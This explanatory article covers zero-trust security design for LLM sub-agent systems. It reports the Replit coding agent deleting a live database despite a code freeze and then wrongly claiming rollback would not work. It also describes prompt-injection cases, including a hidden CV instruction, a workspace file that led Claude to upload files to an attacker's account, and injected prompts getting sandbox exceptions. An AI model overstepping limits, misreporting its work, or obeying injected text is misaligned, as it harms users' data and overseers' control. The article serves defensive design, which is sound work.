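# Zero-Trust Design for LLM Sub-Agents

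## What are sub-agents, and what is zero trust?

Zero-trust design for LLM sub-agents is a way of building AI systems out of several language models without relying on the subordinate ones to behave well. A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is an LLM that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as web search or a command line and continuing based on the results. Many systems now split one job among several agents. A sub-agent, or worker, is an LLM that another program or model starts to do one part of the job, with its own instructions, context and tools. Zero-trust design treats every worker as untrusted, whoever made it and however well it has behaved. Safety then depends on what the surrounding system lets the worker access and how it handles the worker's output.

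The term "zero trust" comes from network security, where it refers to a method for deciding who may use which resource. Much of that method also applies to language models, but its central question, who is making the request, is less useful for deciding access when the requester is a model than when it is a person or a laptop.

### One job, several models

Suppose a user asks for the names of all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This example comes from *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, but a group of agents found the answers.

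Each such group has an orchestrator, the model or program that divides the job, starts the workers and acts on what they return. In Anthropic's system the orchestrator is a language model. It makes a plan and saves a copy outside its context (the text a model has available when it produces its next words), because the system cuts off any text that exceeds the context's length limit. The orchestrator then starts several workers and writes each of them an assignment with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits to the task. Vague assignments worked badly. When the orchestrator asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one worker looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

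A worker normally cannot see the conversation that led to its assignment. In Anthropic's software for building agents, a worker starts with a fresh context, and the orchestrator passes it only the text of the assignment. (A variant, the fork, copies the whole conversation instead.) The developer can also list the tools a worker gets. A code reviewer with tools only for reading and searching files cannot edit anything, because its session has no editing tool. If the developer omits the list, the worker gets every tool available to workers.

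The model relies on the harness, the ordinary software around it, to pass it text, run its tool calls and return the results. To search the web, for example, the worker writes text in an agreed format that names the search tool and the query. The harness recognises the format, performs the search and adds the results to the worker's context as more text. The model then runs again on the longer text. Everything a worker does to the outside world goes through a step like this, so the harness is an obvious place to put controls.

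When the worker finishes, only its final message enters the orchestrator's context, without the searches or their results. This is much of the appeal, since a worker can go through dozens of files and return a paragraph. It also means the orchestrator acts on a short text from a model that has read material the orchestrator never saw. Recent versions of Anthropic's harness scan that message for passages that look like instructions. The scan can neutralize imitations of the harness's own markers and add a warning line at the top, but it never removes or rewords what the worker wrote. The orchestrator then either starts more workers or ends the research. In the 2025 system, a separate agent added the citations at the end.

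Workers can start their own workers, so one request may grow into a tree of agents unless the developer caps its depth. Anthropic accepted this complication to get better performance. On its internal research test, a stronger model leading a group of cheaper worker models beat the stronger model alone by 90.2%. Such systems also used about fifteen times as many tokens (the words or word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat. Both figures are for models from mid-2025.

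### Instructions and data in one stream

The assignment, the search results, and the final message are all text, which a language model receives as one sequence of tokens. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, describes this as a single growing document. The user adds text, the model adds a plausible continuation, a tool adds its result, and the model continues again. If the tool returns an entry from a public issue tracker in which a stranger has written a command, that command is now in the same document as the user's request.

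Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as data, or through a deceived user, and redirects what the model does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and an applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it.

Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command. David C argues that a language model has no place to apply such a fix, because the model only predicts the next token.

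Developers use role tags to mark text as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each its proper weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity alone. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a harmless conversation about gardening, with user tags around all of it, including the model's own reasoning. The reasoning passages still scored 85% on average as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so how a passage sounded mattered more than its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least role confusion to 70% where it found the most.

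Models can be built to separate instructions from data more reliably. In a conventional model, a word has the same numerical representation whether it appears in an instruction or in a document, so the model has to infer the difference from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed this by applying a fixed rotation to the representation of every token that counts as data. In models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, this lowered the average success rate of injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The modification is simple and required no training on attacks, but it protects far less well than a parameterised query, which admits no injections.

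In a multi-agent system, the problem can also spread from one agent to another. A web page may redirect the worker that reads it, and the worker's final message then enters the orchestrator's context as text. The survey *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this cascade among the weaknesses that a single model does not have.

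### From the perimeter to zero trust

For a long time, organisations protected their computers with a firewall between the internal network and the internet, and anyone who had logged in on the inside could reach a great deal. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference document also known as SP 800-207, gives two reasons why this perimeter model failed. An attacker who got past the firewall could move from machine to machine unhindered, which security engineers call lateral movement. And with remote staff, personal devices and cloud services, there was no longer a single perimeter to defend.

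The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised the second point in 2004 under the name "de-perimeterisation". In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised the name "zero trust" for the alternative, a phrase Stephen Marsh had already used in a 1994 doctoral thesis on trust in computing. Kindervag argued that organisations should treat internal network traffic with the same suspicion as traffic from outside. They should secure every connection wherever it comes from, give each user only the necessary access, and inspect and log all traffic. Google built the best-known early implementation, BeyondCorp, after Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign of 2009. Google's staff no longer needed a privileged connection to an internal network. Access to each application depended on the credentials of the user and the device, and working from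 a Google office gave no additional access.

NIST turned these ideas into a general architecture for "a network viewed as compromised". Two functions stand between any subject (a person, device or program) and any resource. The policy decision point decides whether to grant a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, monitoring and closing the connection. If an employee's laptop requests access to the personnel database, the decision point checks the request against the organisation's rules and its records on the employee and the laptop. The enforcement point connects the laptop to the database only after approval. Permission for one resource does not extend to others. The decision may also take the subject's past behaviour into account, which raises its own problems when the subject is a language model.

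Rose and colleagues compare the old arrangement to an airport, where everyone passes through one checkpoint and then passengers and crew mix in the boarding area, all equally trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. The aim of zero trust is to shrink this zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects.

### Older ideas beneath it

An early form of the enforcement point is the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. James Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. He said that it must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to examine completely.

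*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, two of which matter most here. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, even if the component passed an earlier check.

The third idea comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy recounts it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story". Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, was stored in a system directory and had permission to write files there because it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. UT Austin's *The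 Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, explains why the operating system allowed this. The system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, and it did. The compiler held authority from both the customer and the system, and the check could not distinguish which one it was using. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. They call access that a program holds whether or not its present task needs it ambient authority. A worker that receives every available tool because nobody listed the ones it needs has ambient authority.

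A programmer could repair Hardy's compiler, for instance by making customers pass their own permission along with the file name. David C doubts that anyone can repair a language model in the same way and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". That leaves designers to limit the damage. David C argues that they should assume a successful injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. The most damage a component could do with the access it has is usually called its blast radius, and it depends hardly at all on the model's intentions.

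### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a trusted component is one that a system relies on, so that safety fails if the component fails. A trustworthy component is one that deserves that reliance. The system's design determines which components are trusted, so a component can be trusted without being trustworthy, or the reverse. Tymshare trusted its compiler with the billing file, but the compiler was not trustworthy in that position, even though it was not malicious and did exactly what its code prescribed.

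Calling a worker "untrusted" therefore means that the system is designed so that its safety does not depend on that worker, which may be an excellent model that has never done harm. Zero trust still relies on some components. In NIST's architecture, everything depends on the components that make and carry out access decisions, and Rose and colleagues warn that a compromised one could open resources that should have stayed closed.

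The same document shows the limits of the classical method, which checks who is asking and whether that party may have the resource. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with a personnel officer's valid credentials and laptop may still be able to read the personnel database. In a short passage on automated administration, they also note that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task on the attacker's behalf. That was a side issue in 2020, but it is the ordinary case to plan for with language-model workers. A worker collecting the names of board members has a genuine identity, a legitimate assignment and permission to use the web. If a page it reads redirects it, its next request carries the same identity and permission as before, so a check on who is asking will approve both requests. Better proof of which model is running would not change the result. When Liu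 and colleagues apply zero trust to groups of models, they therefore want the system to go beyond identification by treating each model's output as potentially malicious and verifying it before use.

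## What does it mean to place trust in the boundary?

A system that distrusts its workers needs something else to keep it safe. In zero-trust design, that is the boundary, the controls outside the model that determine what a worker can read, change, contact and return. Relying on a boundary means making a stronger claim about it than people usually make about models.

### The definition

Call the boundary B and the worker w, and write B(w) for the whole system that results from running w inside B. Let P be a safety property, which is a statement that some bad event never happens, such as "no customer record leaves the company". Then:

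> B is adequate for P if, for every possible worker w, B(w) satisfies P.

In logical notation this is ∀w: B(w) ⊨ P, with ∀ for "for every" and ⊨ for "satisfies".

A model acts only through the text it produces, so "every possible worker" means every rule for choosing the next text from the text received so far. This includes a careful model, a confused model, a model that a web page has redirected, one that its maker sabotaged, and a program that types destructive commands at random. The designer does not need to know which of these is running.

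This is why the claim doesn't depend on facts about the particular worker. Suppose engineers have established the claim for B and then learn that their worker passed ten thousand safety tests. The result doesn't strengthen the claim, and failures wouldn't weaken it, because the claim already covered workers that would fail every test. Each result would matter for a claim about the model itself, such as "this model will not leak customer records".

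In practice engineers are never quite certain that a boundary is adequate. Let A stand for the event that it is. A violation can happen only if A is false, so

Pr(violation) = Pr(not A) × Pr(violation | not A) ≤ Pr(not A).

The worker's character affects only the second factor, the chance that a flawed boundary lets something bad through. If reviewers put the chance of a flaw at 2%, the chance that something bad gets through is at most 2%, even with the worst worker. Training the worker to behave well lowers that risk, but zero trust requires the system to be acceptable at 2%, without counting any benefit from training.

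The definition also requires a single boundary, fixed in advance, that holds every worker. It would be much easier to show that each worker could be held by some boundary of its own, but that would not help a designer who does not know which worker is inside.

A boundary can be adequate without being useful, since one that blocks everything is adequate for every safety property. P must also be a property that a boundary can enforce. If a worker may return free text, no boundary is adequate for "the answer is true", because some possible worker writes falsehoods.

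The definition changes how to test such a system. A thousand uneventful runs with a good model are weak evidence about B, because the model may never have tried anything that B needed to stop. Testers learn more by replacing the model with a script that makes the worst requests they can think of. Any harmful request that gets through refutes the claim, but the test cannot prove it, however many requests B blocks.

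### Robust safety

Programming language researchers have studied the same kind of claim for ordinary code, where they can sometimes prove it. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) addresses how separately written programs, once combined so that they can cooperate, may interfere with each other in unexpected ways. Miller wanted a way to combine even "potentially malicious components", and built a programming language called E and a virus-safe desktop to demonstrate one. The approach relies on object capabilities, which are references to objects that also serve as permission to use them, so a piece of code can affect only the objects to which it holds references.

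Suppose a program keeps a number in a memory cell and needs that number never to change, but code from strangers has to read it. The program can hand the strangers a wrapper instead of the cell:

```
def read_only(cell):
    def read(): return cell.value
    return read
```

The outside code receives the function `read`, not the cell itself. However often it calls `read`, it can't change the number in the cell, because it has nothing that can write. Nobody has to inspect the outside code to know this.

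Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, turned this reasoning into a theorem and verified it with the proof checker Coq. In their example, a program puts the number 2 in a cell, shares a read-only wrapper, and exports a function asserting that the cell still contains 2. The theorem establishes robust safety, which means that the assertion never fails, whatever code surrounds the program. The surrounding code may not contain assertions of its own, since an attacker could make those fail at will. *Robust Safety for Move* (2021) gives a parallel definition for Move, a language for blockchain programs, in which "for all attackers" is a quantifier in the formula, like "for every worker" above.

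The precondition of this proof may be its most useful part for sub-agents. Before sharing the wrapper, the programmer must show that whatever the cell contains is itself safe to share. Swasey and colleagues call such contents "low values", meaning values from which no code can extract a direct reference to private state. A number is a low value. But if the cell contains a reference to a second cell, the reader obtains that reference and can write to the second cell. Similarly, a worker with read-only access to a folder cannot alter its contents, but if one file contains a database password and the worker can connect to the database, it gains all the access that password grants.

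The wrapper protects the number from change but does not keep it secret, so the same boundary can be adequate for one property and worthless for another. Trusting the wrapper also means trusting the language it is written in. The three lines above are in Python, where the guarantee fails because a program can look inside a function and pull out the variables it has captured. Swasey and colleagues prove their theorem for a small language that does not allow this.

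### What still has to be trusted

In security engineering, the trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a safety claim to hold. Removing the worker from this set still leaves many parts that must be trusted.

| Part | What the safety claim needs from it |
|---|---|
| Isolation software, and the hardware below it | Code that the worker runs cannot reach files or networks outside the permitted paths |
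| Harness | It runs only the tools this worker has, and checks each call before acting |
| Proxy (a program that relays network traffic) | It refuses every connection that the policy forbids |
| Credential store | It keeps passwords and keys away from the worker and uses each only for its own service |
| Written policy | Its rules, if enforced, really do guarantee P |
| People who set the policy | They understand the task and do not widen access for convenience |

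Buying one of these parts does not supply the others. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a harness does not itself isolate anything. Isolation depends on where the harness runs the agent's work and on the controls around it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, reports that the widely used isolation software proved dependable and that the failure came in a proxy Anthropic had built itself. The proxy checked each connection's destination against a list of permitted sites. That list had to include Anthropic's own API, because the product, a desktop assistant called Cowork, cannot function without it. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could get Claude to upload other files to the API with an attacker's key, which delivered them to the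 attacker's account. The proxy worked as specified, but its rule did not guarantee the property its designers wanted, so the mistake belongs as much to the policy row of the table as to the proxy row. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

Anything that can grant an exception also belongs in the trusted computing base. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands in a restricted area called a sandbox, but a process outside the sandbox decides whether the restrictions apply to each command. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt, or a user tired of clicking "approve", can get this process to run a command unrestricted. The original version of Cowork had no component that could make exceptions. The definition covers every possible worker, including the most persuasive, so a boundary that can grant exceptions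 in response to a worker's arguments has to withstand any argument a worker could make.

The orchestrator is easy to forget. If it has broad access and acts on what a worker returns, the bad event can happen through the orchestrator while the worker's sandbox stays intact. Anthropic's engineers warn against trusting a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results because the output came from "us". B(w) is the whole system, so either the orchestrator needs its own boundary or something has to limit what a worker's answer can cause.

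Much trust remains, but it now rests on components that are easier to check and repair than a language model. Anderson required a reference monitor that people could examine completely, which is out of reach for a modern operating system with millions of lines of code. Engineers can still read a proxy's rules, attack them deliberately and fix what they find, and each fix holds for every worker that later runs behind that proxy. They can't yet do this with a language model's weights. The same few components also serve thousands of different workers and tasks, so each hour of review benefits all of them.

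### A deletion without an attacker

Prompt injection gets most of the attention in this field, but boundaries also protect against accidents that involve no attacker. In July 2025, tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding agent of Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on Lemkin's posts, the project was under a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change to live systems. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually.

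When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an apology and an explanation that it had panicked. The explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because it came from the same agent that had just been wrong about the rollback.

The agent's access is more informative. Whatever form the freeze took, the agent could still delete the live database. Here, P is the requirement that the live database stays unchanged during the freeze. Some possible worker would violate P by deleting the database, so the arrangement was inadequate from the start. Checking the agent's permissions would have revealed this before anything happened, without anyone needing to predict that this agent would delete the database.

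Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of the development and live databases, better rollback and a "planning-only" mode. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the separation would "prevent this categorically". That is the right goal, and it is realistic if the agent in development has no working route to the live database. No worker can get around the planning mode if the harness withdraws every tool that can make a change. But if the mode only tells the model to plan, it is an instruction the model can disobey, as the freeze was.

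### From the model to its reach

In *The Untrusted Tenant*, Zenla and Huang use the Replit case to argue that "autonomy plus access" is enough to cause damage. They want organisations to ask "what can this model reach?" instead of "is this model safe?". They compare this to cloud computing, where providers run programs for customers who distrust one another on the same machines, without trying to judge which customers are honest. Unlike those programs, an agent makes up its actions as it runs, so there is no finished program to review and approve beforehand.

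Zero-trust designs treat prompt injection, credential misuse and poisoned memory as results of the same problem, ambient authority, or standing access. Filtering for each one separately means adding filters indefinitely, whereas removing standing access addresses many of them at once. For instance, a stolen credential is of little use if it covers only one task and expires with the session.

Zenla is the chief technology officer of Edera, which sells isolation software and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument does not depend on Zenla's word, though, and most of it is sound. It is too optimistic where Zenla and Huang contrast a model's safety, which nobody can fully guarantee, with its reach, which they describe as enforceable. Reach is enforceable only as far as the boundary is correct, and Anthropic's proxy shows how a careful team can get the boundary wrong.

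OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, takes a similar position. It writes in its guide that authorization controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned", which is close to requiring that they hold for any worker. OpenAI also separates an agent's reachable surface, which is everything it can access, do or contact, from its effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible once the controls are in force. If an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, a rule that a person must approve each reply limits what the agent can send. But the agent has still read sensitive records, and the information may get out along another permitted path. Both companies sell agents, so their advice that customers plan for those agents going wrong carries some weight. The advice is also convenient for them, since OpenAI's guide leaves whoever deploys an agent responsible for the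 outcome.

In a more sweeping version of the argument, agents are untrustworthy by nature because no training can remove prompt injection. A professional red-teamer (someone who attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses) made this argument in 2026 and published a small design with it. A long-lived master model talks to the user and splits the task into steps, and each step goes to a short-lived worker with only the tools it needs. Passwords stay in a locked file, and a tool uses each one only on the website it belongs to. Between workers, another model checks for output that drifts from the goal, and ordinary code then marks the output as data and removes what the next step does not need.

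The locked file fits the definition well. If the tool works, no worker can reveal a password, because no worker receives one. The drift-watching model does not fit, because some possible worker will write text that it accepts. The designer has asked sceptical readers to break the system, for example by getting the file to release a password to the wrong site. This is the right test, but inviting it does not show that the system would pass. The principle does not need the sweeping premise, because even if a perfectly reliable model existed, a designer who could not tell it apart from the others would still want the boundary.

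### Containment among other kinds of trust

Containment is only one way organisations come to rely on AI. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eighteen senior practitioners, conducted in March and April 2026, in fields from telecommunications and defence to banking and government. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else. They disagreed about how to achieve this, and the paper groups their answers into four approaches.

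Some practitioners measure outcomes and correct the system as they go, which works when feedback arrives quickly and mistakes are survivable. A development lead in airline crew planning said that airlines had relied for decades on optimisation software whose workings they could not see. Others extend traditional engineering, using staged tests and risk analysis. An architect of driver-assistance systems, whose target is a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, admitted that the field does not yet have the methods to show this for AI: "We don't have trustworthiness at all". A third group accepts that output varies and tries to keep it within a tolerable range. A defence practitioner in this group described an internal test in which a prompt injection got a ship-surveillance system to talk about puppies. The only remedy was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned.

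The remaining approach, which Bosch and colleagues call containment-based trust, treats the model as untrusted and relies on the architecture around it. Its clearest advocate runs digital services for a national government and handles the personal data of millions of citizens. About 94% of the development staff there use generative AI every day, while the rules for its use still lag behind. The team's first rule is "zero trust LLM", which means that software masks personal data before any model receives it, so the model cannot disclose a masked name, whatever its maker, training or instructions.

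Bosch and colleagues use "containment" in a looser sense than the definition, to include having one model check another and having a model answer from retrieved documents. These measures make bad output less likely and may be well worth having, but a badly behaved model can still get past them. So only some of what practitioners call zero trust protects a system regardless of the worker's character.

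The main drawback the researchers report is cost, because containment can require duplicate models, segregated data and additional infrastructure. Organisations with weaker requirements choose something cheaper. The researchers insist that the four approaches are not successive stages, and many organisations use several at once. They interviewed eighteen people, chosen for variety, so the study cannot show how common containment is or whether it works better than the alternatives. It does suggest that people arrive at the idea independently when the data are sensitive and they cannot vouch for the model.

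### Anthropic's guide and its critics

The best-known statement of the approach for companies is Anthropic's guide from May 2026. Its announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), summarises zero trust as "trust nothing, verify everything, and assume breach has already occurred" and warns that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. The guide grades its controls in three tiers of strictness and sets out an eight-phase plan for introducing them.

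The most useful distinction is between hard and soft boundaries. Code outside the model enforces a hard boundary, such as a missing tool, an expired credential or a blocked network route. A soft boundary, such as an instruction to ask before deleting files, works only if the model cooperates. Anthropic's account of containing Claude makes the same distinction. Controls on the environment limit what an agent can reach, while training and instructions shape "only what the agent tends to do". In the sense used above, a hard boundary can be adequate for some property, but a soft boundary alone never is, because some possible worker ignores it. Soft boundaries are still useful for cases that nobody anticipated when writing the hard ones. The danger is mistaking a soft boundary for a hard one, which is roughly what happened with Replit's freeze.

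The guide also promotes "least agency". The term comes from the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines it as granting agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* puts it more plainly: "grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task". Least privilege might allow a worker to read the customer database. A designer applying least agency would also ask whether the worker needs to write its own queries, or whether a tool that looks up one customer by number would do. The narrower tool is a hard boundary, but least agency is a soft one where it means having a person watch the agent more closely.

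*Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by the access-control software vendor Pomerium, stresses that the guide puts identity first because without it nobody can attribute an action to a particular agent. A boundary also needs the caller's identity to apply the right permissions, but a hijacked worker still passes the identity check.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, by a writer with more than a decade in the subject, calls the guide a commercial because it names no authors and cites no sources. The guide's history of zero trust goes straight from Marsh's 1994 thesis to the NIST document of 2020, omitting Saltzer and Schroeder, the Jericho Forum, Kindervag and Google. It also claims that all US federal agencies had a single 2027 deadline for adopting zero trust, but there was never such a deadline. The critic finds the security advice competent but argues that readers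 can judge the parts they cannot check only by the errors they can catch. This objection holds for the guide's statements about current threats. It matters less for the controls, because their origins are better documented elsewhere and readers can judge each one without knowing who recommended it.

Both this critic and the commentary in *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* see value in the guide's test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. A tedious obstacle stops only attackers who give up, so relying on one means assuming that the attacker will. The critic doubts that automated attackers are as tireless as the test implies, because running models costs money. That is a fair point about how likely an attack is and a reason to keep some tedious controls, but it does not make them adequate.

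Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, complains that the guide is "not advocating anything new per se" and applies methods from slower, more predictable systems. The lack of novelty seems harmless. Neither Saltzer and Schroeder's principles nor the definition requires programs to be predictable. But predictability matters when writing the policy, because least privilege requires knowing what access a task needs, and an agent often discovers this only halfway through. Designers then have to choose between interrupting the work and granting access that may turn out to be unnecessary.

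Rosenquist also complains that the plan is unrealistic, because businesses resist disruption, approvals take time, and the controls may be out of date before they are in place. Many organisations have not finished ordinary zero trust either. The US Department of Defense has 91 activities to complete by 2027 and more demanding objectives for 2032. Developers can partly avoid this problem with sub-agents, because they can limit a new one to two tools and a disposable environment without first reorganising the company's network. But if the job requires an old system whose only account has full access, someone has to build a narrower way in or accept that a failure could affect everything the account controls.

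*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* raises the more technical objection that an agent can have a verified identity, a sandbox and an approved list of tools, and still take a permitted action that nobody wanted. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and pays to renew it. The vendor and the amount are both within its limits, but no one asked it to enter into a contract.

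The commentary proposes a short-lived grant for each operation, such as permission to run the tests in one repository for the next five minutes. A component outside the agent checks the grant before acting, and a sub-agent receives a narrower grant than its parent. This would stop the renewal if the issuer of the grants recognises a renewal as a new commitment. The issuer therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base. If the issuer is a language model that reads the worker's reasons for requesting a grant, a sufficiently persuasive worker can obtain any grant it requests.

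## Why does a clean record not earn trust?

People usually earn access by working well for a while. A new bookkeeper starts by entering invoices and may get authority to pay them after a year without mistakes. It seems natural, then, to give a sub-agent with a thousand clean runs wider permissions than one that started yesterday.

Most language model systems in use are non-deterministic, which means that the same input can produce different outputs, so a good result one day does not guarantee a good result the next. This is a weak reason for distrust, because engineers can remove most of the variation and a clean record would still not justify wider access.

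### Where the variation comes from

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should give the same text.

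In practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because rounding has discarded the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

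A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and it groups the additions differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. A repeated request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities. Where two tokens are nearly tied, this changes which one the model picks, and the two texts diverge from there.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test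 on a smaller model, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42.

Such slowdowns discouraged adoption. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed determinism could cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, which may be why operators mostly kept the technique for debugging and verification. The slowdown has since shrunk. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reached identical outputs at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. *Detent* also reports that, on an ordinary server, changing only the load changed the answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

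*BlockLock* (2026) notes that reproducibility is still uncommon in everyday service. Where it exists, it holds only for a fixed installation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of GPUs can change a model's answers.

### How much agents vary

An agent calls its model many times, and each call builds on the text so far, so one different token early on can lead to a different course of action. *WatchPoint* (2026) includes two experiments in which the same model made a first attempt at the same 980 web-programming tasks at temperature zero. The experiments did not differ in any way that could affect that attempt, yet 113 tasks passed in one and failed in the other.

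*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task from two benchmarks, one for customer service and one for general assistants. The researchers set the temperature to zero except on reasoning models, which do not let users change it. A model that succeeded in a fraction q of its runs at a task scored (2q − 1)² for consistency on it. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

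Consistency was low for every model. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because a large model can approach a problem in more ways. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also made some models succeed less often, even though most models handled broken tools well.

Newer models are still unreliable on hard work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues gave seven current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit all five times. The count does not show whether models solved those tasks sometimes or never. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) measured variation between runs directly, using financial research agents. Two runs of the same model on identical data reached different conclusions 12%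 to 20% of the time, depending on the model.

The *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tasks were hard by design, however, and results vary less on easier work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a computer desktop five times each. It fully completed 42 every time, two four times, and six never. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. The share of cases the agents solved on some attempts but not others was 32% to 36% with a weaker model and 7% to 8% with a stronger one. Results seem to become more consistent as models master a kind of task, so an argument for distrust based on variation will weaken over time.

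What varies between runs also matters. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 runs of six older models. Repeated runs mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The arguments (the details passed to each tool) were less alike, at 0.69. Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict task failure. That is reasonable for the wording of a search query, but the recipient of an email is also an argument, and a boundary has to control who receives the company's data.

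### A repeatable worker can still fail

If engineers removed all variation from a worker's behavior, it would be a fixed function from inputs to outputs, and some inputs would make it do harm. A clean record would prove only that the inputs tried so far are not among them. Running those inputs again would add no information, because the outputs can't change. A worker can also fail consistently, as GPT-6 Astra did in its six desktop failures.

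The same has always been true of ordinary software. Butler and Finelli observe in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that programs do not wear out as machine parts do. A program's faults are present from the start, but it still fails at unpredictable times because its inputs are unpredictable. A research worker is an extreme case, since it rarely reads the same collection of web pages twice.

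Making a model more consistent may do little to make it more correct. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 50 clinical tasks, with five runs of each task. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed medical orders in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it ordered something on some runs and nothing on others. Temperature zero made this installation exactly repeatable, so the researchers used 0.05 for the steadier condition. The orders then varied much less, but the two models passed only 31% and 22% of their runs, compared with 30% and 18% at the higher temperature.

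Some designers nevertheless want determinism as a safety measure. *The Family of “Least X” Principles*, which proposes ways to contain AI components, includes a principle of "least surprise", under which outputs should be "maximally predictable and deterministic". It recommends setting the temperature to zero, using fixed rules to break ties, and logging every seed (the starting number that determines a random-number generator's output).

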